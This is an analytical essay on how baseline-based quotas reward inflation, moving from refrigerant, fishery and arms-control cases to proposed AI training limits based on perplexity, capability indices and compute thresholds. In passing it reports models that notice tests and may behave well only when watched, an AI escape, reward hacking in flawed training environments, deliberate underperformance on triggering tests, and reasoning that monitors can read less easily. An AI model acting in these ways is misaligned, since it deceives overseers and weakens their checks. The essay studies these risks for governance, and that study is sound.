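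SMM's *Air conditioning start-up in peak season* (2021) reports that Sanmei, another large producer, instead cut output by 6 percent and sales by 20 percent in the first three quarters of 2020 to limit its losses. Investors generally preferred Juhua's approach because they expected market share in the reference years to determine later quotas.

The pandemic had reduced demand and the industry had too many plants, which could also explain the low prices, so the companies' own explanations are better evidence that they were chasing quotas. An official at Sanmei told the reporter that sales in 2023 would no longer affect its quota, so there was no reason to keep selling at a loss. Yonghe, another producer, had already stopped making R32, partly because it had produced enough to expect an adequate quota.

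National figures fit this account. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note, shows that HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell. The note calls this a significant achievement because those countries did not yet have to reduce anything. But 2022 was the last reference year for China and most other developing countries, and some producers had told reporters they would cut output once it ended, so at least part of the fall was probably the end of a surge.

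The resulting limits are loose. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* puts China's HFC consumption in 2023 at 85 percent of its baseline, so China could have increased it by nearly 18 percent without breaking the freeze. It is unclear how much of that room came from inflated production, because China's baseline also includes the 65 percent addition for older gases, which alone would have raised the limit above recent HFC use.

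Other countries had unusually low HFC consumption in the same reference years. A Montreal Protocol decision published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat concerns countries whose consumption fell during the pandemic and would probably exceed their baselines in 2024. Fixed reference years can therefore penalise a country for a bad period as well as reward another for a deliberate increase.

India is now in its last reference year. Its environment ministry has told officials to allow no new HFC capacity for refrigerants and similar uses after 31 December 2027. The ministry's memo, *Restriction for production of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) while granting environmental clearance* (2026), also says that the system for permitting production will take account of the capacity operating on 1 January 2028. Production until the end of 2026 raises the national limit. A plant that opens in 2027 will be too late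 to raise the limit, but it may still help its owner claim a larger share.

The government has not decided how to divide the limit among companies. *Who gets the spare space on India's power grid?*, from the Indian brokerage newsletter The Daily Brief by Zerodha, reports that producers are racing to expand anyway. The chairman of SRF, one of these producers, told investors in January 2026 that rising seasonal demand should help "maximize our production quota under the Kigali framework" (transcript of SRF's *Q3 & 9M FY26 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). But SRF also had an ordinary reason to produce more, because China's quotas had restricted supply and kept world prices high. The limits on one group of countries were therefore making it profitable for another group to produce more during its own reference years.

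### Fishing quotas and catch history

Many governments divide a fishery's total permitted catch among boats according to what each caught in the past. Iceland did this for cod and other bottom-dwelling fish in 1984, using catches from the previous three years. In Alaska, the halibut quotas that took effect in 1995 were based on catches from each owner's best five years between 1984 and 1990.

These quotas are usually shares of a fixed total, as in the second column of the missile table. If every boat doubles its catch during the reference period, the shares stay the same, but the owners have burned more fuel and there are fewer fish left. An owner who holds back to protect the stock gets a smaller share. Fishers may start building up their catch history as soon as they expect quotas, even before they know which years will count. Some regulators therefore announce control dates to warn that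 catches after those dates may not qualify.

Alaska's rule limited how much one exceptional year could raise an owner's allowance. If an owner normally landed 10 tonnes a year but landed 20 in one of the years that counted, the five-year average would rise by 20 percent, to 12 tonnes. The reference period had also ended by the time the regional fishery council approved the plan in December 1991.

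Fishers' efforts to build a catch history are hard to separate from ordinary competition. By the early 1990s, Alaska's main halibut grounds opened for only a few days a year, often for 24 hours at a time, and crews already fished as fast as they could. An owner with a larger catch might have wanted more quota later, or just more halibut that day. The Chinese refrigerant makers provide clearer evidence because they kept selling at a loss and explained why.

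### The freeze on missile launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, signed on 26 May 1972, that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Launchers under construction counted in full toward the limit, unlike unfinished battleships at the Washington conference, which had counted in proportion to how much of the ship was built.

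This favoured the side that was still building. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based launchers in 1967. American officials estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,618, including those under construction. The agreement gave no figures for land-based launchers, but it banned new ones after 1 July 1972. That was five weeks after the signing, probably too little time for either side to plan many extra silos.

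For missiles on submarines, the agreement set a starting level of 656 launchers for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union, again including those under construction. The United States could go up to 710 and the Soviet Union to 950, but each additional launcher had to replace an older one, much as Britain's two new battleships replaced four others.

The Soviet Union was trying to catch up with the United States, and probably did not build all these silos to get a higher limit. Its land-based launchers increased from about 300 in 1966 to about 1,500 in 1971, but the build-up was well under way before the talks began in November 1969. The agreement preserved the lead in launcher numbers that the Soviet Union had gained by the time of signing.

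The United States accepted fewer launchers partly because it had no plans to build more during those five years. It also had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and a lead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Each Minuteman III missile carried three warheads but counted as one launcher. The United States could therefore add thousands of warheads without breaking the freeze, and the Soviet Union later did the same. Both sides kept competing in weapons the agreement did not count, as had happened with cruisers after 1922.

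Many American politicians disliked the unequal numbers. In September 1972 Congress approved an amendment from Senator Henry Jackson, asking the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. When the two countries' leaders met in Vladivostok in 1974, they agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers in total.

### A production ban that ignores existing stocks

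Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are the fissile materials used in nuclear weapons. Since the 1990s, governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of these materials for weapons. If it applied only to future production, each country could keep everything it had made before the treaty took effect.

In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed on a mandate to negotiate such a treaty. The Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon, who had led the consultations, left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks, because governments could not agree. The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2009 it adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations, but Pakistan then prevented them from starting.

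Pakistan objects that a ban on production alone would make India's advantage permanent. India has a large amount of plutonium from power reactors outside international inspection, and could use some of it for weapons. Pakistan also objects to the 2008 decision that let India import nuclear fuel, since India can now run inspected power plants on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover past production too, to reduce the difference between their stocks.

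The size of that difference depends on what one counts. Public estimates for early 2025 give India and Pakistan between 170 and 180 warheads each, and Pakistan has a substantial stock of enriched uranium. India's lead looks much larger if all its reactor plutonium counts as weapons material, although India may want most of it as fuel for future reactors. Old stocks would also be harder to check than new production, because inspectors would have to reconstruct decades of secret records.

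Pakistan completed more plutonium production reactors at Khushab while it was blocking the talks, and India also kept producing fissile material. If the treaty exempts existing material, each year without an agreement lets both countries add to what they may keep. The 1967 cutoff in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempted existing arsenals, but most of the treaty's members had no weapons programme to expand during the negotiations.

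A limit on AI training could have the same problem. If it restricted new training runs but did not cover existing models, data and chips, a country that was behind might refuse to sign until it caught up, while one that was ahead would have a reason to prolong the talks and keep building.

### Quotas for chips and data centres

A quota based on the chips each developer had on a chosen date would reward buying more before that date, just as a quota based on past training compute would reward unnecessary training runs. The Chinese refrigerant producers had to accept losses to raise their baselines, but inflating a baseline might cost an AI company very little, because it could rent out the extra chips or use them to serve customers until the agreement began.

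The supply of chips limits how far everyone could do this. If chip makers already sell all they can produce, any extra chips one developer buys are chips another can't. A coming quota would then raise prices and move chips towards the richest buyers without adding many to the world's total. Developers would also keep old chips they would otherwise retire, since each might count towards the right to run a newer one later.

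Drafters could choose a date in the past, but AI companies are growing so fast that an old date would mean a severe cut. If a lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a quota equal to last year's holdings would require it to switch off three quarters of its chips. Developers would press for a recent date, which would be easier to prepare for.

An average over several years would not help as much as it did in Alaska. If a company's stock of chips were constant, doubling it for the last six months of a three-year reference period would raise the average by 17 percent. If its stock were already doubling every six months, having twice as many chips as planned during the last six months would raise the average by about 51 percent, because those months already account for about half of the total.

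Data centres would also raise the question disputed in the case of the Mutsu, which is how to count something unfinished. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The Daily Brief by Zerodha mentions a proposal by the Adani Group for an AI data centre in Odisha, in eastern India, costing 1 trillion rupees. A rule that counted only working chips would ignore the unbuilt parts of both projects. One that counted everything under construction, as SALT I did, would reward companies for starting many sites before the deadline, even if they had no chips to put in them. Counting each site in proportion to how much of it is complete would reduce the gain from just starting work, but inspectors would have to decide when a data centre is, say, 60 percent complete.

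The unit in which a quota is measured also matters. A quota on the number of chips would encourage companies to replace old chips with faster ones, much as navies replaced old battleships. A quota on total computing power would avoid this, but companies could still improve their algorithms.

No government has adopted compute quotas based on past holdings. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the same training limits for everyone, so it doesn't need a baseline of past holdings. The closest proposal is AI Futures Project's plan, in which the American government would decide how much of their compute companies must not use to develop new models. If the government set the same percentage for every company, one with twice as many chips could use twice as much compute for development. Because the percentage would apply to current holdings, there would be no reference date for companies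 to rush to meet. But every chip a company bought after the rule took effect would still increase the amount it could use, so it would have a reason to keep buying for as long as the rule lasted.

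## Common ceilings on AI capability and what they leave uncounted

A common ceiling forbids every developer to train a model above a certain level of capability, so a company gains nothing from having owned more chips than its rivals on some chosen date. If the ceiling also covers existing models, no company can join an exempt class either. G in the earlier formula is then zero, and nobody rushes to qualify for an exemption.

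Developers still have reasons to hurry or to cheat. Suppose the ceiling is 100 points on some test, the leading company is at 95 and a follower is at 60. The follower is allowed to climb to 100, and its investors may press it to get there sooner. The leader has only five points left, so it will look for improvements that the test doesn't measure, much as navies turned to cruisers after 1922. Either company also gains if a model that should score 105 scores 99, because the company can then keep developing it.

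Late in 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic debated in public what a ceiling on AI should measure.

### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI paused training after the escape in the summer and also moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a further reason for slowing down: early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Rivals can catch up while one company pauses, so a company that wants to slow down would prefer a limit that also binds its rivals.

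On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki concludes that developers should compare their progress by how well their models predict.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With the natural logarithm, which is the usual choice, a loss of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.70 means about two.

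OpenAI published its own models' scores for the first time, although this showed competitors how far it had got. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the figures for the two oldest models below. The rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's reply. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where higher is better.

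| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Pachocki also expects auditing models for bad behaviour to become harder, because they will more often detect that they are being tested.

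Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would promise not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow the first, so this is a phased agreement in which development stops at a measured level and continues once a safety milestone is met.

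Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman immediately backed Pachocki's proposal. But Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should start.

Loss has advantages as a trigger. It sums up broad ability in one number, and it keeps falling after models reach top marks on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it after the first stage of training, before the second stage turns the model into a product.

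### The room left to climb

If the first limit were a loss of 0.70, OpenAI's unreleased model would be 0.032 above it. The time left before reaching the limit would depend on how fast loss is falling.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months (early February 2027) and to 0.68 in four months (late March 2027). At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half.

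The newer rate rests on less than a year of models. 机器之心 reports that METR estimates a speed-up of roughly four to ten times, which would put 0.70 about two to four and a half months away. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is partly a measurement error. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the older scores.

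Even the longest estimate at the newer rate leaves little time for a negotiation. Two governments signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests to 150 kilotons almost 21 months before the limit was due to begin. If AI companies waited as long between agreeing on a limit of 0.70 and applying it, at least one of them would probably have passed it by then. The companies would have to decide whether that company could keep its model. If it could, the ceiling would become a cutoff that exempted any company that had crossed it in time. Pachocki's proposal does not deal with existing models. Setting the limit safely below every current model's loss would postpone the problem, but the limit would restrain nobody for a while.

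Followers have much further to go. A company whose best model matched GPT-4o on OpenAI's scale would be 0.204 short of 0.70. Covering that distance would take sixteen months at OpenAI's current rate and more than nine years at its earlier one. A ceiling of this kind doesn't require the company to hurry, but because the leader would have stopped at the limit, each month of hard work would narrow the gap more than it would in an open race. And since Pachocki foresees a series of limits, a company that reaches the first one late may not be ready when it is lifted.

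### Scores that are not on the same scale

Two companies can report different losses per token for equally good models. Suppose one company's software divides a passage into 100 tokens and another's divides it into 200, and both models have a total loss of 76 on the passage. The first company reports 0.76 per token and the second 0.38.

Davidmanheim's first objection is that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic's later figures support this. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra is not close to three times worse at anything. Tokens explain only part of the difference, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which Anthropic does not have.

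Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was easy. Davidmanheim answered that a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why a common rule needs correcting to be fair.

Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem in the example, and the arithmetic is easy. Agreeing on the text is harder. It would have to be text that no company had trained on, and somebody would have to keep it secret from all of them. A body of code would favour companies that specialise in programming.

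Letting each company use its own scale works for publishing figures but not for setting limits. thezvi thinks it is good enough for a start, since the direction of each company's curve matters more than its height. But a rule that allowed each company to lower its own loss by 0.03 from its level on a given date would be a baseline, and it would have the defect described in the previous section, because a company that rushed to a lower loss before that date could reach an even lower one afterwards.

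### Anthropic's reply

thezvi called on Anthropic on 30 November to publish its own scores. That day Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and into securing its models' weights. At OpenAI's current rate of progress, six weeks are worth about 0.018 of loss, so the delay would cost a company more than half of the distance between OpenAI's unreleased model and 0.70.

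Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. The loss fell slowly from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, stayed there until early 2025 and then dropped to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Three unreleased models reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The November model scores 186.3 on the capability index, about seven points above Fable 5.2, and Anthropic already uses it internally. A ceiling that applied only to released models would not cover the models most likely to speed up the companies' own research.

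Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most serious is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for doing them well. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

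Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The omission would have mattered a great deal. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 had only a slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A ceiling set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's loss might have stopped GPT-4.5 and little else OpenAI released before 2026.

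Since then the mismatch has gone the other way. Loss has been falling several times as fast as before, but capability indices have not sped up nearly as much. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that reasons at length before it answers may solve harder problems without predicting text any better. METR calls this a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports. Whatever the cause, nobody can yet translate a loss of 0.70 into a level of capability, so negotiators who set a limit on loss would not know which capabilities it ruled out.

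Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so none of this refutes the proposal. Kaplan's argument is mainly a reason to take the other measurements seriously.

### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can easily make loss look worse. For example, they usually shrink the adjustments to a model late in pretraining, which lowers its loss. They could change how they do this, train the model partly on goals other than predicting the next token, or just test it on text in an unfamiliar format. The loss would rise, but the model might be as capable as ever after reinforcement learning.

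An engineer choosing between two equally good training methods would learn to prefer the one with the worse pretraining loss, even without intending to cheat. The choice wouldn't hurt the company, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss and employees don't use it in their work.

A company has more to lose by lowering its score on a broad capability index, because it must either make the product worse or deliberately misreport what the product can do, which auditors are more likely to discover. Developers might also deliberately make their models underperform on any test that triggers a limit.

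Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, agrees that developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim accepts this for a company that sabotages its score on a known set of text, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game. The two views are closer than they seem. Loss is a good measure of who is ahead because it is hard to improve by trickery, but developers benefit from a worse score under a ceiling. OpenAI's published figures could therefore be a fair record of its progress so far but become unreliable once a limit depends on them.

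### Pushing effort into the second stage

The third drawback is that developers might shift their effort to the second stage of training if they could no longer improve pretraining. Kaplan expects them to take smaller, cheaper base models and apply far more reinforcement learning to them. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the second stage, where the limit would not count it.

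In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. If the scoring has a flaw, the model learns to exploit it instead of doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also gives figures from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the second stage together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

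| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which suggests that limiting pretraining would make AI less safe. But these are four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

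OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of what the model is doing. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan concedes the point and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But better pretraining can also improve the AI models that do the monitoring, and Kaplan concludes that restricting only pretraining is the greater risk.

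The data can't show which company is right about safety. The prediction about incentives is more certain because it doesn't depend on which stage is more dangerous. Companies that can't use their chips and researchers to improve pretraining will use them for something else, and reinforcement learning has already produced large gains at a constant loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the time to look for better training methods to use once the limit lifts.

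### Adding other measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tracking overall capability would catch o3. Both companies say they fear AI systems improving their successors without human oversight, and the third measure is closest to that.

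More measures leave fewer places to hide progress, but they take effect at different times. A company can stop pretraining when the loss gets too low, but it can measure a finished model's capability only once it has the model. Kaplan would address this partly with outside evaluators who work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's, and test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Amodei has proposed that companies also wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research.

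Measuring how much AI speeds up research is harder still. The companies don't disclose most of the relevant facts, such as how many experiments an AI agent ran and how long people would have needed to do the same work. Lorica nevertheless thinks that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual scores.

### Research that accumulates behind the limit

A ceiling on what a model can do does not stop anyone from learning how to build a better one. Stein-Perlman considers this a basic fault of every limit on capability. Researchers can run small experiments, find better algorithms and prepare better data without training a model above the limit. When the limit lifts, they can use everything they have learned.

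Figures from earlier sections give a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Suppose a ceiling lasts two years, the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, and a company's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. By the end, the company needs a ninth of the compute for the same result and has sixteen times as many chips. Its first run after the ceiling could be equivalent to one with 144 times the compute the company had at the start.

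Without the ceiling, the company would have reached that point through several models, each somewhat better than the last. Safety researchers could have studied each one and found its faults before the next arrived. With the ceiling, the researchers might go straight from the oldest model to the newest. The Soviet Union similarly used the nuclear test moratorium to prepare for much larger bombs.

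The calculation probably exaggerates, because it assumes that research goes as fast under the ceiling as without it. AI models now do part of the research, and a company held at a loss of 0.70 doesn't have the help of a model at 0.60. The ceiling therefore slows research if its speed depends mainly on having the best models, but not by much if good experiments depend more on people and chips. Pachocki thinks that AI could contribute to an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which suggests that a limit might be most useful before such models exist. But reinforcement learning could keep improving research assistants at a constant loss, and the ceiling would then gain less time than the loss figures suggest.

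Accumulated research can also leak, and more of it would build up the longer a pause lasted. Stein-Perlman expects that China would steal it and that the United States would then suddenly abandon its limits. A secret algorithm is much easier to copy than a data centre, and a government that had never agreed to the ceiling could use it immediately.

The value of a ceiling therefore depends on the plan for lifting it. Pachocki ties lifting it to a safety milestone, which gives companies a welcome incentive to work on monitoring, but also an incentive to announce that they have succeeded. Stein-Perlman and Davidmanheim both think that a limit on pretraining alone is too weak. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and would rather limit the compute used for development or impose delays before deployment. Davidmanheim wants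 all training to stop until there are agreed rules.

### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws already apply the same threshold to every developer, but they measure training compute instead of capability. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26. Developers may cross these thresholds, but they then have duties such as publishing safety plans or reporting incidents.

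Followers have no reason to race to reach a common ceiling, since nobody there is waiting for the next phase. Companies still have the other two incentives, to improve their models in ways that don't use more compute and to stay below the ceiling to avoid some work.

One reason for legislators to choose compute is that it is easy to estimate and check. Another, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, is that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But the article also cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 in two and a half years. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as in the estimate cited earlier, the same drop takes about 25 months.

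Better data may improve training efficiency more than better algorithms do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer methods 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 data and methods together needed about a forty-fourth of the compute that the 2019 versions did. The largest of these models used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold in the American laws, so the exact ratios may not hold for frontier models. Still, a company can improve its models by cleaning its data without moving closer to a compute threshold.

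What counts as training compute also varies. Estimates usually include only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and all later work on the model. The EU counts more, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for later training. Only the broad count puts the model above 10^26. A company facing a rule that uses the narrow count could move compute into the later stages, as Kaplan fears it would under a limit on loss.

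California's earlier bill, SB 1047, set a second threshold for developers who modified existing models. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model, while using less would have produced only a "derivative". A developer planning to use slightly more could have ended its run early to stay under the threshold and got nearly the same result. The governor vetoed the bill, so the threshold never took effect.

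Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected early on that such laws assume better AI comes from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so the suggestion that it was stalling now looks wrong. But the objection to the laws still holds, because the improvement did not need ever larger runs.

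### Are developers sizing models to stay below the line?

On the day of Kaplan's reply, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Some of the most capable models in the world are therefore below the threshold that California and New York set to identify frontier models.

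The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not keep these models below the 10^26 threshold on purpose. A company avoiding the threshold would want to use as much compute as it could without crossing it, and would finish at perhaps 9 × 10^25. Models far below the threshold look more like the products of a company that did not need more compute. Kaplan attributes their low compute to rapid progress in algorithms, and thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10^26 in one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. It would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

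Since June 2026, Anthropic has also asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. This is good evidence against deliberate avoidance, but it isn't conclusive. A company that already publishes safety plans would find the extra duties easy to meet, and might not mind if its rivals had to meet them too.

No public evidence shows that any other developer has chosen a model's size to avoid a legal threshold. Such evidence would be hard to find. Economists look for this behaviour by counting cases on each side of a line, such as firms with 49 employees and firms with 50, but few frontier models appear each year and most companies keep their compute secret. Outside estimates that can be wrong by a factor of two cannot distinguish a model at 9 × 10^25 from one at 1.5 × 10^26. A mild duty to publish documents may also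 be too small a burden to make a developer change a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A ban at the same level would give developers a much stronger reason to stop just below it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds only to decide which models deserve closer inspection, and updating them as technology changes. Lowering a threshold is simple when it triggers a reporting duty, because developers of older models just have more to report. But lowering the threshold for a ban would bring back the problem that a common ceiling was meant to avoid. If a limit fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, every model between the two would already exist, and developers who expected the change would have had a reason to train more of them.

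## Whether AI limits would entrench today's leaders

A ban that spares existing models mainly benefits the companies and countries that are ahead when it begins. Many critics of AI limits think such a ban would also keep them ahead. Their argument has four premises: a limit freezes the ranking of developers, a high rank in AI brings lasting power, those who are behind can foresee this, and they will therefore refuse to sign or race to improve their rank first. If all four are true, the limit either never takes effect or causes the race it was supposed to prevent.

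The debate is mostly about China, because a limit without it would leave the closest rival of the American companies free to continue.

### Does a limit freeze the ranking?

A common ceiling on capability tends to narrow the leader's advantage, because the leader stops while everyone else keeps advancing. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts China eight months behind the United States. If American companies stopped today and Chinese ones advanced as fast as the Americans had, China would catch up in eight months.

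Chinese companies might take longer to catch up, because some of their progress depends on American progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled chips, espionage and especially distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one, as sources of this dependence. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. AI Futures Project counts this among the reasons for the United States to slow down even without a treaty. After a complete stop, though, Chinese companies could still learn from existing American models, so copying would help them until they had nearly caught up.

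Countries can also be ahead in chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. A ceiling on model capability would not change that ratio. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine copies for every Chinese one and use them for research, business or military planning. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies compete with each other. But if five American companies split the American compute equally, each would still have about 1.8 times as much as all of China.

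China can't quickly change this by itself. McGuire expects it to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, gives about 4 percent, and adds that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that it smuggles in or uses remotely. An agreement that let China buy chips freely could therefore change the ranking more than any ceiling would, while one that kept today's export controls would preserve much of it.

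Exemptions preserve the leaders' advantage more directly. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a company could keep a private model trained with five times the compute a newcomer could ordinarily use. Whether an agreement would entrench today's leaders therefore depends on what it limits and what it exempts.

### Does a high rank bring lasting power?

President Trump said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", Asia Times reports. Anthropic makes a more careful version of this case, arguing that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms for its use, so democracies have to lead.

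Even an eight-month lead could matter if AI models double in capability every four months, as McGuire writes. At that rate, the leader's models would be four times as capable, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. A summary of Anthropic's evidence from Fudan University in Shanghai gives the same doubling time. In that summary, capability is measured by the length of the tasks models can handle, which rose from about four minutes, done reliably, in March 2024 to twelve hours for later models. Handling tasks four times as long makes a model more useful, but it does not make its owner four times as powerful.

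*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. A country with weaker models can also work around another country's lead. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that China might put good-enough AI into hardware from barracks to factory floors, while trying to stop the United States from turning better models into real advantages.

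The best reason to think a lead could last is that AI now helps build its successors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. If the country with the best models also has the best research assistants, a small lead could grow without extra effort. That hasn't clearly happened so far, since Chinese firms have released cheap models this year that match ChatGPT and Claude on key benchmarks.

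The premise is unproven, but belief in it can still cause an agreement to fail, because a government that sees even a one-in-ten chance of permanent subordination has a strong reason to reject second place.

### Why followers are suspicious

Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wants everyone to slow down while it stays in front. In his essay, Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Two months before the essay, Anthropic called for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

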